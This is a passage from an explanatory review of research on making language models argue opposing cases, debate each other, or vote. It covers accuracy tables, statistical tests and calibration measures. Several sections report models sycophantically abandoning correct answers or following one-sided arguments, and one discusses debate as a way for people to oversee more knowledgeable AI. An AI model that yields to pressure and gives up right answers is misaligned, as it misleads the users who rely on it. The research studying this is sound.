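Here *OC* is the share of questions on which the antithesis reached a different answer from the thesis. On grade-school maths, GPT-5-nano was right 84.4% of the time after synthesis and GPT-5 was right 82.0% of the time. But GPT-5-nano's antithesis seldom disagreed with its thesis, so its dialectic score was only 63.0, against 77.5 for GPT-5. The score is a sensible way to grade a debating exercise but an odd measure of answer quality, because a model gets credit for arguing against correct answers.

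All 21 models were less accurate on average after synthesis, both on the maths problems and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. On maths, the smallest loss was 3.5 percentage points, for o3, and the largest was 40.2, for GPT-5-chat, which fell from 96.4% to 56.2%. On MMLU, the losses ranged from 0.7 points for o1 to 37.7 for GPT-5-chat. The effect varied a lot by subject. Some models improved in particular MMLU subjects, and Llama-3.3-70B lost little accuracy in elementary mathematics but a lot in areas such as moral disputes.

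Abbasloo takes these losses as a sign of fragile reasoning. They show that many models abandon a right answer when an opponent is required to object, especially when the prompt sounds like a request for a change. They are weaker evidence that weighing two cases is harmful in itself.

The starting accuracy explains much of the contrast between the two studies. GPT-5 began at 96.8% on maths. If it had given up one right answer in twenty, it would have lost 4.8 points, while correcting every error would have gained only 3.2. A model that starts at 53.4% would lose only 2.7 points at the same rate and could gain up to 46.6. A scaffold that helps a model whose first answers are often wrong can therefore hurt one whose first answers are mostly right, even if the second model gives up right answers no more often.

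### Why a model yields to an argument

A model may change its answer because an opposing argument is good or merely because one is present. *Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025) studied this using political questions, which have no answer key. Four models rated 62 propositions from the Political Compass test from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), first without an argument and then with one for or against each proposition. GPT-4 wrote the arguments, and Kaur checked their quality by hand. Each figure below is an average over the propositions from ten runs with different wordings, with the argument included in the original question.

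| Model | No argument | Supporting argument | Refuting argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −0.38 | 0.39 | −1.04 |
| Mistral | −0.28 | 0.79 | −0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.31 | 0.57 | 0.07 |

Command R and Mistral moved in whichever direction the argument pointed. DeepSeek-R1 moved only in response to refuting arguments. Llama 3.2 became more favourable after both supporting and refuting arguments. But when the refuting argument came in a second turn, after its first answer, it became less favourable, as expected, moving from −0.29 to −0.62. The models' positions hardly changed on some propositions, such as the claim that one's own race has superior qualities, but changed easily on others, such as whether punishment should matter more than rehabilitation.

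Kaur's term for this, a sycophantic tendency, may be too harsh, since an argument is a kind of evidence and a reader who is never moved by one isn't reasoning well either. In a second dataset, stronger arguments also had a different effect from weaker ones, which suggests that the models respond to more than the presence of text. But it is worrying that a single argument on either side could move the same model's average across the middle of the scale. When a prompt gives only one side, the fact that this side was included is better evidence about who wrote the prompt than about the question.

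There are a few plausible reasons for this. The argument becomes part of the text the model continues, so it can steer the answer just as the model's own opening can. In the writing that models learn from, people often follow an objection with a concession. Developers also train models on human ratings, and people tend to like being agreed with. A prompt that produces an objection and then asks for a revised answer also implies that the first answer needed revising. These reasons apply even when the user hasn't expressed an opinion, and doing so adds further pressure.

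In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues asked models to review and correct their own reasoning without feedback from an outside source, such as a calculator or an answer key. Accuracy did not improve, and sometimes it fell. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban and colleagues challenged the answers that ten models gave on seven classification tasks. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and every model became less accurate.

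The 2026 experiments on follow-up wording suggest that this result is weaker in newer models but still present. To revise well, a model needs something the first answer lacked, such as a calculation, a document or a fact it had overlooked.

### A judge who hears both sides

If a single argument is so persuasive, an obvious remedy is to show the judge an argument for each side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with people and language models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The researchers study whether debate could help people supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves, but the set-up is close to a scaffold with a separate judge.

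They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technical developments such as supersonic airliners and images of black holes. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds, in at most 100 words a turn, and saw each other's speeches only after each round. In the comparison, one copy defended either the true or the false statement, and the judge could question it. Judges chose a statement and gave their confidence before and after each session. Accuracy and changes of answer below are percentages, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change in accuracy.

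| Judge | Advocates heard | Accuracy | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (80) | One | 51.3 → 48.8 | 22.5 | 20.0 | 57 → 73 |
| People (92) | Two | 41.3 → 57.6* | 4.3 | 20.7 | 58 → 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One | 84.4 → 76.6* | 11.5 | 3.6 | 85 → 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Two | 85.3 → 78.9 | 8.9 | 2.6 | 86 → 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | Two | 84.8 → 90.4* | 1.0 | 6.6 | 87 → 87 |
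| Gemini 3 Flash | Two | 92.9 → 96.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 96 → 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two | 91.8 → 91.3 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 95 → 95 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 86.4 → 84.8 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 89 → 90 |

People who heard one advocate often changed their minds to no benefit, as one would expect if they tended to follow an advocate who was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They also became much more confident. People who heard two advocates corrected 19 wrong answers and gave up 4 right ones. They had started below 50%, so even guessing would have raised their score, but they would have lost about half of their right answers, far more than the 4 they gave up.

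The models had less to gain because most of them already knew the facts. Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy with one advocate and with two, though the loss with two was not quite significant. GPT-5.2 improved, and the rest showed no clear change. It is therefore a little too simple to say that two advocates help people but not models.

In another experiment, the prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4 a true or a false belief about the general topic. With one advocate, accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when it was false, so the judge moved towards the advocate both times. With two advocates, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. These shifts were small and not significant, but the same pattern appeared in every experiment with several judges. It seems that a judge who sees both cases can find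 support for what it already believes. Some models did better. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a false belief, went from 3.5% to 20.2% after a debate. In a scaffold, the first answer acts as the prior belief, which is a good reason not to show it to the judge.

Using more judges helps only if they stay independent. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion, and judges in the minority switched 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for the majority. Counting votes did better. People who discussed the debate in groups became more confident but no more accurate. Discussion did raise accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models, but their judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may not explain the gain.

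Carro and colleagues contrast their results with those of an earlier, more hopeful study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan and colleagues (2024). In that study, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and debate helped both human and model judges. Debate probably works when it gives the judge information it lacks. When debaters had no such advantage, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found little benefit over asking the judge directly, and sometimes a loss when the judge was the same model as the debaters. When a model argues with itself, the judge is also the same model, and both advocates know only what the judge knows, though the model may recall something it left out of its first answer, as ChatGPT-4o did in Hills's chats. Giving the critic a search tool or a new document is therefore likely to help more than another round of argument.

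### Three failures and their signs

A model that yields to the last case it read tends to repeat that case's sentences in its conclusion, without answering the reasons on the other side. In one of Abbasloo's examples, DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered an arithmetic question about nutrition, read a fairly weak objection, then wrote at great length and ended by restating the objection.

The surest test is to swap the cases and ask again, which can reveal a bias toward either position. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found an advantage for the second speaker when debaters take turns. In Carro and colleagues' debates, where both sides wrote at once, small models instead favoured whichever case came first. Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 83.3% of the time when the true case came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. An average over both orders would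 have hidden this bias. If a verdict changes with the order, the model hasn't weighed the cases, and the user should treat the question as open.

Splitting the difference is harder to catch because the result sounds reasonable. The typical sign is a conclusion that neither case argued for and no evidence supports, such as a number halfway between two estimates when one of them came from a plain mistake. Another sign is "it depends" with no explanation of what it depends on. Multiple-choice tests can't detect this failure because they don't offer a compromise as an answer. The experiments above may therefore make reconciliation look more decisive than it is in ordinary use. A user can ask the model which observation would show its conclusion to be wrong. If the model can't name one, the conclusion probably has no content. In the school example, "later starts have both benefits and drawbacks"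 would fail this test, while "the notes are consistent with a gain of about 1 point" would pass.

A synthesis that only restates the first answer usually opens with a polite nod to the objection and then repeats the original reasoning in nearly the same words. GPT-5's synthesis on the physics question was of this kind. Keeping the first answer is often right, so the sign to look for is a missing reply. The model should be able to quote the strongest objection and say which part of it is false or irrelevant, and the prompt can require this:

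> Quote the strongest point against your first answer. Keep that answer only if you can say what is wrong with the point or why it doesn't matter.

The instruction makes a model drop a right answer when it can't refute a misleading objection to that answer. The instruction is safest when the objection rests on something the user can check.

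## Testing whether answers become more accurate

Candussio's scaffold raised accuracy by as much as 42 points, and Abbasloo's lowered it by as much as 40. Both figures compare a model's answers at the start of a scaffold with its answers at the end, so they can't show what caused the change. A scaffold adds an opposing case, more text for the model to reason in, another attempt at the question and a hint that the first attempt may have been wrong, and any of these can change accuracy on its own.

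### What to compare the scaffold with

The weakest baseline is a direct answer with no reasoning before it. A fairer baseline is a plain chain of thought, from a prompt such as "Let's think step by step", because the model then reasons without arguing against itself.

A scaffold usually produces more text than one chain of thought, so a test also needs a majority vote at matched compute. If a chain of thought takes 300 tokens and the scaffold takes 1,500, the tester samples five chains of thought and takes the most frequent answer. This can be hard to beat. Suppose each attempt at a yes-or-no question is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of five attempts is then right with probability

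$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k}\approx 0.68$$

A scaffold that reached 65% would look useful beside a single answer but would do worse than asking five times and counting.

In the remaining baseline, the model revises its answer without arguing an opposing case, using a prompt such as "Check your answer, then give your final answer." This shows how much of the change comes from a second look. Running the plain prompt twice is also useful, because a model that samples its words at random will change some answers even with the same prompt.

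### Counting the flips

Here is an invented example. A model answers 200 questions and gets 140 right without the scaffold and 144 right with it. The tester sorts the questions by both results:

| | Right with scaffold | Wrong with scaffold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 126 | 14 | 140 |
| Wrong without it | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

The scaffold repaired 18 answers and broke 14. The other 168 questions came out the same both ways, so they don't help to tell the two prompts apart. McNemar's test therefore uses only the flips. If the scaffold had no effect on accuracy, each flip would be as likely to be helpful as harmful, like a coin toss. With *b* helpful flips and *c* harmful ones, the test value is

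$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(18-14)^2}{32}=0.5$$

The usual threshold is 3.84, which chance alone exceeds about 5% of the time. A value of 0.5 is far below it, and 32 coin tosses give a split at least as uneven as 18 to 14 about 60% of the time. A split of 22 to 10 would have exceeded the threshold, as would the same flip rates on about 1,540 questions, because the test value grows in proportion to the number of questions. The scaffold may still be slightly useful, but 200 questions are too few to show it.

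The flip rates are more informative than the net gain. This scaffold repaired 30% of the wrong answers (18 of 60) and broke 10% of the right ones (14 of 140). Call these rates *h* and *r*. For a model that starts with accuracy *a*, the expected gain is

$$(1-a)\,h-a\,r$$

which is positive only when *a* is below *h*/(*h* + *r*), or 75% here. With the same rates, a model that starts at 60% would gain 6 points and a model that starts at 90% would lose 6. Real flip rates differ between models, so nobody should use this formula to predict a result for a new one.

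### Two-sided prompts in a single context

In Argument Generation, the model argues for and against every candidate answer before choosing one. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy tested it on nine models and nine datasets, which makes 81 combinations. It beat both a direct answer and a chain of thought in 38 of them, and beat chain of thought alone in 47. (They also give the second figure as 45.)

These counts make the method look more successful than it was, because a combination counted as a win if either of the method's two versions beat chain of thought. One version is plain, and the other spells out unstated assumptions. Separately, the plain version beat chain of thought in 42 combinations and the other in 38, so each won about half the time. The wins were somewhat bigger than the losses. The better version gained 15.4 points on average where the method won and lost 7.0 where it didn't.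 For the worse version, the averages were 11.5 and 10.3.

The method helped all nine models on IBM-30K. The task there is to rate the quality of arguments, so writing out arguments is an obvious help. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, most models did worse with the method than when they answered directly. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 64.1%, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 82.5% to 80.3%.

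TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, should suit the method because the obvious answer is often wrong. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own answers, arguing both sides raised its score to 91.9%, from 82.3% with chain of thought. On the multiple-choice version, its score fell from 65.5% to 56.4%. GPT-4o-mini also graded the written answers, so some of the gain may come from answers that sound more careful but aren't true more often.

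The average gain in accuracy over chain of thought was about 3 points for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters and about 1 point for the largest models. On two datasets of social bias, some of the more capable models gained little or lost accuracy. Large models may argue too persuasively for wrong options, so Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy propose having a weaker model write the arguments and a stronger one rank them, but they didn't test this.

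Yao (2024), in *Large Language Models are Contrastive Reasoners*, tried a much shorter prompt, "Let's give a correct and a wrong answer." It raised GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 35.9% to 88.8%. This gain is less impressive when compared with the results of the other prompts Yao tested. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on AQUA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

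| Prompt | GSM8K | AQUA-RAT |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 35.9 | 41.3 |
| Give a correct answer | 75.9 | 71.7 |
| Give a correct and a wrong answer | 88.8 | 62.2 |
| First the correct answer, then a wrong one | 89.7 | 58.7 |
| First a wrong answer, then the correct one | 86.1 | 69.3 |
| Think step by step | 90.9 | 70.1 |
| Think step by step and give both answers | 89.5 | 71.3 |

On GSM8K, 40 of the 53 points came from asking for a correct answer without mentioning a wrong one. Chain of thought did better than any of the contrastive prompts. Asking for the correct answer first also scored higher on GSM8K than asking for the wrong one first, even though a wrong answer that comes second can't have influenced the correct one. The prompt probably helped mainly by getting GPT-4 to show its working.

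Contrastive prompting beat chain of thought on five of 12 datasets, tied on one and lost on six. Its worst losses were on tasks with many exact steps, such as keeping track of shuffled objects (44.4% against 93.1%). It did better on common-sense questions, including StrategyQA, where GPT-4 scored 73.4% with contrastive prompting and 69.8% with chain of thought. It also did better on StrategyQA when each method's answer was chosen by a vote among ten samples, with GPT-3.5 scoring 67.9% against 61.6%.

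The wrong answers were often deliberate mistakes, such as subtracting two numbers in the wrong order. Nobody would defend an answer like that, so it is hardly an opposing case. In 23 of a sample of 120 problems that the model failed to solve with this prompt, the correct answer was labelled "wrong".

Both experiments are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4 gained so much in Yao's experiment because the baseline didn't let it write out its reasoning, which reasoning models now do by default.

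### Debate against a majority vote

In multi-agent debate, several model instances each answer a question, then read one another's answers and revise their own. A tester can take a majority vote of the initial answers without running the models again.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) made this comparison with five instances on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single instance, 73.8% for the best form of debate and 76.9% for a vote on the first answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote was more accurate than the debate even though it used less text.

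Results differed by subject in ways the averages don't show. With Qwen, the vote beat the best debate format by a wide margin on simple arithmetic (99% to 76%) and by a smaller margin on GSM8K. On the other five benchmarks, that debate format scored higher on four and tied on one, and its average across the five was about 1.3 points higher. With Llama, the vote beat the same format on five of the seven benchmarks.

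Choi and colleagues also offer a theory of why debate adds so little. In a simplified version with two possible answers, each instance is like an urn that holds *α* balls for the right answer and *β* for the wrong one. It draws a ball to choose its answer. It then reads *n* answers from its peers and adds a ball for each. If every instance starts with the same mixture, each of those answers is right with probability *p* = *α*/(*α* + *β*), and the expected share of right balls afterwards is

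$$\frac{\alpha+np}{\alpha+\beta+n}=\frac{p(\alpha+\beta)+np}{\alpha+\beta+n}=p$$

So the average belief in the right answer never changes, however many rounds the debate lasts. A process with this property is called a martingale.

In the urn model, an instance updates its belief by counting answers, without weighing the reasons for them. An instance that could tell a sound argument from an unsound one would give right answers more weight, and its belief would drift towards the truth. The theorem therefore describes a debate in which the arguments don't matter, and whether real debates are like that has to be tested. Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of the five instances stayed nearly flat from round to round, so the arguments in their debates seem not to have mattered.

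Freezing an instance's answer as soon as it was right raised Qwen's average after five rounds from about 71% to 83%. This method requires an answer key, but it shows how much debate could gain if models stopped switching away from right answers. A practical substitute, in which an instance keeps any answer that matches the majority, reached about 76%, just short of the plain vote.

Mixing different models doesn't solve the problem. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared the accuracy of each group's vote before and after two rounds of debate. Debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, seven on MMLU and four on GSM8K, with average changes of −3.4, −3.4 and +0.3 points respectively. Each run used 100 questions, so many of the individual changes are within the margin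 of error, but the drop in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA is unlikely to be due to chance.

The group of one Llama and two copies of Mistral did worst, falling from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU. The group with one of each model gained most, rising from 57.8% to 63.4%. Three very unequal models can easily give three different answers, which leaves a vote without a majority, so debate may be most useful here. Overall, models switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than from wrong to right. Wynn and colleagues then told the models that they would score points only for correct answers, but this didn't reduce the harmful switches.

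### Debate against revising alone

A debate also lets each copy of the model revise its answer, which might help even without discussion. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separated the effect of revising from the effect of discussion. Ten copies of a model answered a question, revised twice and then voted. In the debate condition, each copy read the other nine copies' reasoning before revising. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In a "noise" condition, it read reasoning about unrelated problems from the same dataset.

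GSM-Hard is GSM8K with larger, more awkward numbers, and MMLU-Hard covers difficult subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The table gives accuracy in percent. The Qwen result on GSM-Hard is based on 1,017 questions, and all other rows are based on 100.

| Model and test | One answer | Debate | Noise | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
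| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

In the first two columns, Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard more than doubled with debate. But Qwen did even better after reading reasoning about unrelated problems, so the gain can't have come from what the copies wrote about the question. The unrelated reasoning may have helped a little, for example by showing useful arithmetic. Self-correction beat debate in every row, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Debate was significantly worse than the better of the two controls in four rows, though not in either row for Llama.

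The results in the rows with 100 questions are less precise than they look. Each row combines three runs, but the margins of error are calculated as if the results came from 300 separate questions.

The flip rates differed widely between models. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's copies changed 6.9% of their right answers to wrong ones after reading the other copies' responses, and corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers. By the formula above, an exchange with those rates would raise accuracy only if the starting accuracy were below about 73%. Ministral's copies changed 70.0% of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected 10.7% of their wrong answers, which lowers the threshold to about 13%.

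These debates, however, did not require any copy of the model to argue an opposing case. The copies read each other's answers, which were often the same. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against sharing answers between copies, but weaker evidence against deliberately arguing the other side.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) came closer to testing one. Two instances of a model answered the question, rebutted each other and gave closing statements, and then a moderator gave the verdict. The debate, a single answer and a vote among three answers could each use at most 960 generated tokens per question. MuSiQue questions require linking two to four facts from a set of passages. Accuracy is in percent.

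| Model and test | One answer | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MuSiQue (300 questions) | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MuSiQue (300) | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K (150) | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM8K (150) | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Debate was more accurate than the vote only in the first row, where it corrected 47 of the vote's wrong answers but changed 37 right answers to wrong ones, giving a McNemar value of 1.19. For Ministral on MuSiQue, it corrected 27 answers and made 33 wrong, giving a value of 0.6. Neither difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, which requires a value of at least 3.84.

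Methods with the same token limit also don't necessarily use the same amount of compute. On MuSiQue, Llama typically generated 518 tokens for a debate, 26 for a vote and 9 for a single answer. A nine-token answer contains almost no reasoning, so even the small gain in the first row may come from giving Llama room to reason. On GSM8K, the debate split its token limit into seven turns of 64 to 192 tokens, which may have left too little room for a worked solution.

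Hu and colleagues also tried a one-step opposing case. They showed Llama its answers to 127 MuSiQue questions on which its three votes had agreed, and asked it to give exactly one reason each answer might be wrong and decide whether to change or keep it. Llama proposed a new answer all 127 times, including the 66 times its original answer had been right. The prompt might have triggered a tendency to back down, or Llama might just have been following the requested format in the most natural way. They didn't run a version that asked for a reason the answer might be right, which could have separated these explanations. Either way, the request gave Llama no way to report that it had found no error.

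### Results that favour disagreement

The best evidence for debate comes from *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026), which paired two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They answered 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. In one question, talent and effort each help students get into elite institutions, and the two have a correlation of −0.66 among admitted students. The models had to decide whether talent affects effort. The correct answer is no, because a less talented student needs more effort to get in, so selection alone can produce the correlation.

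One model, chosen at random, answered first. The other looked for flaws but could agree, which ended the debate. If it disagreed, the first model could defend or change its answer, and the second had the last word if they still disagreed. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 78.0% before debate to 87.5% after, and Qwen3's from 84.2% to 89.4%. The gains were larger on counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different. On these, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 80.0% and Qwen3's from 71.5% to 80.4%.

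These gains are far too large to be chance with so many questions, and they can't come from the weaker model deferring to the stronger. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so settling every disagreement with a coin toss would give the average of their accuracies, about 81%. Always siding with Qwen3, the stronger model, would give 84%. The debates did better than both, so something in them helped identify the right answer.

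The gain could have come from the arguments or from the extra thinking that each disagreement prompted. Comparing accuracy before and after debate can't separate the two, and taking several samples from each model might have produced part of the same gain. Still, a critic that was a different model and didn't have to object did much better here than identical copies did in the other experiments.

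In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed what the instances read. Before each round, another model selects the answers that disagree most with one another and with the majority, and the instances see only those. If two instances answer A and a third answers B, the two that chose A see only the argument for B. The prompts also include a measure of each answer's uncertainty and the result of the last vote. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six benchmarks.

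| Model | Ordinary debate | Majority vote | Debate with selected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.9 | 49.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.3 | 61.4 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 72.2 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Selected disagreement beat the vote with all four models. Adding only the uncertainty measure or only the vote result to ordinary debate did worse, so choosing what each instance reads seems to matter. The smallest model gained the most, mainly in simple arithmetic (59.9% to 74.7%) and GSM8K (49.4% to 61.5%), while its accuracy in medicine hardly changed. The result is promising, but the vote used only the first answers and so took less compute than the debate. A vote with the same compute might close part of the gap.

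### When an opposing case adds more than another sample

A vote asks the same question repeatedly, so it works best when the model's mistakes are scattered. If attempts tend to share their mistakes, extra ones add less. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for this. When *N* estimates are equally reliable and each pair has correlation *ρ*, averaging them is worth only as much as averaging

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

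independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, five attempts are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of attempts is worth more than 2. An opposing case sends the model down a different route, so it may contribute more than another copy of the usual answer.

The formula assumes that the estimates are right on average. If the model usually makes the same mistake, voting lowers accuracy. When each attempt at a yes-or-no question is right 40% of the time, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time. An opposing case can help most on these questions, provided the model knows the missing fact or can look it up. For example, ChatGPT-4o's first account of the "too much choice" effect omitted the failed replications, and a vote among similar answers would have omitted them too. By contrast, a vote over a few more attempts will usually correct a slip in long division, and an opposing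 case that repeats the calculation only adds one more attempt to that vote.

Hu and colleagues' results show how hard it is to exploit this. On the 127 questions where Llama's three votes agreed, debate corrected 17 wrong answers that a vote among those three could not have fixed, but it also made 18 right answers wrong. On the 74 questions where all three votes differed, it corrected 16 answers and made only 2 wrong. Ministral showed the same pattern more weakly, with 14 answers corrected and 9 made wrong out of 93.

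It would be sensible to save effort by sampling three answers and running the scaffold only when all three differ. In the study's data, this beat the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, though neither gain was significant. It also does not correct confident mistakes. To catch those, the user needs another reason for suspicion, such as a question about a popular finding or a premise that might be false.

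### Reasoning models that already object to themselves

A reasoning model may already have raised objections in its chain of thought, since its training rewards exploring several routes and backtracking from contradictions. In preliminary runs, Vamosi and Forkert found that both models tended to overthink the questions and doubt their answers, so they told the first speaker to be more confident. Instructing such a model to doubt itself further could do more harm than good.

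Abbasloo's results fit this. Even o3, which had the smallest loss on maths, and o1, which had the smallest loss on MMLU, gained nothing on average by debating themselves. The gains in *CRAwDAD* came from using a different model as the critic. These are only two studies, and both used models that are now well behind the best, but they suggest that a reasoning model gains little from being told to argue with itself and more from an objection it wouldn't have raised on its own.

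A test on a current model has to count the chain of thought in the matched budget, even if the user never sees it. The right comparison is the same model with a larger reasoning allowance and no scaffold. The questions also need to be hard enough, because by the formula for flips, a model that already gets 97% right would have to correct wrong answers at more than 32 times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones for its accuracy to improve. Where the chain of thought is visible, the tester can also check whether it already contained the scaffold's main objection. If the model had rejected that objection for a good reason, asking for it again adds nothing new.

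## Testing whether stated confidence becomes more reliable

Asking a model to argue both sides could be useful even if it corrects no answers, as long as it helps the user decide which answers to check. In Koriat and colleagues' experiment, writing reasons against their answers improved people's calibration. A language model may well state lower confidence after writing objections to its own answer. But if its stated confidence drops as much for right answers as for wrong ones, the drop doesn't help the user decide which to check.

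### Three measures

Suppose a model gives *N* answers and states a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* that each one is right. Let *o<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the two:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.25.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

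$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert c_k-p_k\rvert$$

Each group has *n<sub>k</sub>* answers with mean confidence *p<sub>k</sub>*, and a share *c<sub>k</sub>* of them were right. Koriat and colleagues' calibration score uses the squared difference between *p<sub>k</sub>* and *c<sub>k</sub>*.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For a set *R* of right answers and a set *W* of wrong ones,

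$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|R|\,|W|}\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in W}\Bigl(\mathbf 1[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[p_i=p_j]\Bigr)$$

A score of 0.5 means that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

The three measures can disagree badly. In this invented example, a model gives ten answers and gets seven right.

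| Stated confidence | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every answer | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 on every answer | 0.21 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 on right answers, 0.4 on wrong ones | 0.076 | 0.26 | 1 |

Lowering every figure from 0.9 to 0.7 makes the calibration perfect, but the figures still don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This is general hedging, and a user could get the same result by subtracting 20 points from every confidence figure the model gives. The last row has the worst ECE because its figures are too low for the right answers and too high for the wrong ones, but it is the only row from which a user can tell which three answers to check.

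The Brier score combines both qualities. If *a* is the model's overall accuracy, and every answer in a group has the same stated confidence, then

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-c_k)^2-\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(c_k-a)^2+a(1-a)$$

The first term is Koriat's calibration score. The second measures discrimination and is subtracted; it is larger when the groups differ more in accuracy. The third depends only on how many answers are right. For the three rows above, the sums are 0.04 − 0 + 0.21, 0 − 0 + 0.21, and 0.076 − 0.21 + 0.21. A scaffold can therefore improve the Brier score by hedging, by discriminating or just by correcting answers, and the total doesn't show which.

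### A case for every candidate answer

The best evidence that arguing for other answers can improve discrimination is fairly old. *Think Twice Before Assure* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to estimate how far to trust an answer the model has already given. For each possible answer, a separate prompt tells the model that the answer is correct and asks it to explain why. A new prompt then lists all the explanations and asks for the model's best guesses, each with a probability. Li and colleagues repeated this last step with the explanations in different orders and averaged the probabilities for the original answer.

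They tested it with GPT-3.5 on six datasets. The model judges whether a film or product review is favourable in IMDB and Flipkart, and whether one sentence follows from another in SNLI and HANS. CommonsenseQA and PIQA test everyday knowledge. The table gives AUROC for several ways of getting a probability. In "ordinary reasoning", the prompt contained the same number of explanations, but the model had written them as normal chains of thought, without an assigned answer to defend. "Varied prompts" means combining the model's guesses from several wordings of the prompt.

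| Dataset | Guesses only | After ordinary reasoning | After a case for each answer | Same, without shuffling | Guesses, varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.828 | 0.724 | 0.879 | 0.759 | 0.877 |
| Flipkart | 0.793 | 0.766 | 0.813 | 0.717 | 0.764 |
| SNLI | 0.636 | 0.671 | 0.779 | 0.706 | 0.690 |
| HANS | 0.533 | 0.537 | 0.699 | 0.607 | 0.719 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.694 | 0.787 | 0.835 | 0.803 | 0.787 |
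| PIQA | 0.768 | 0.813 | 0.834 | 0.804 | 0.879 |

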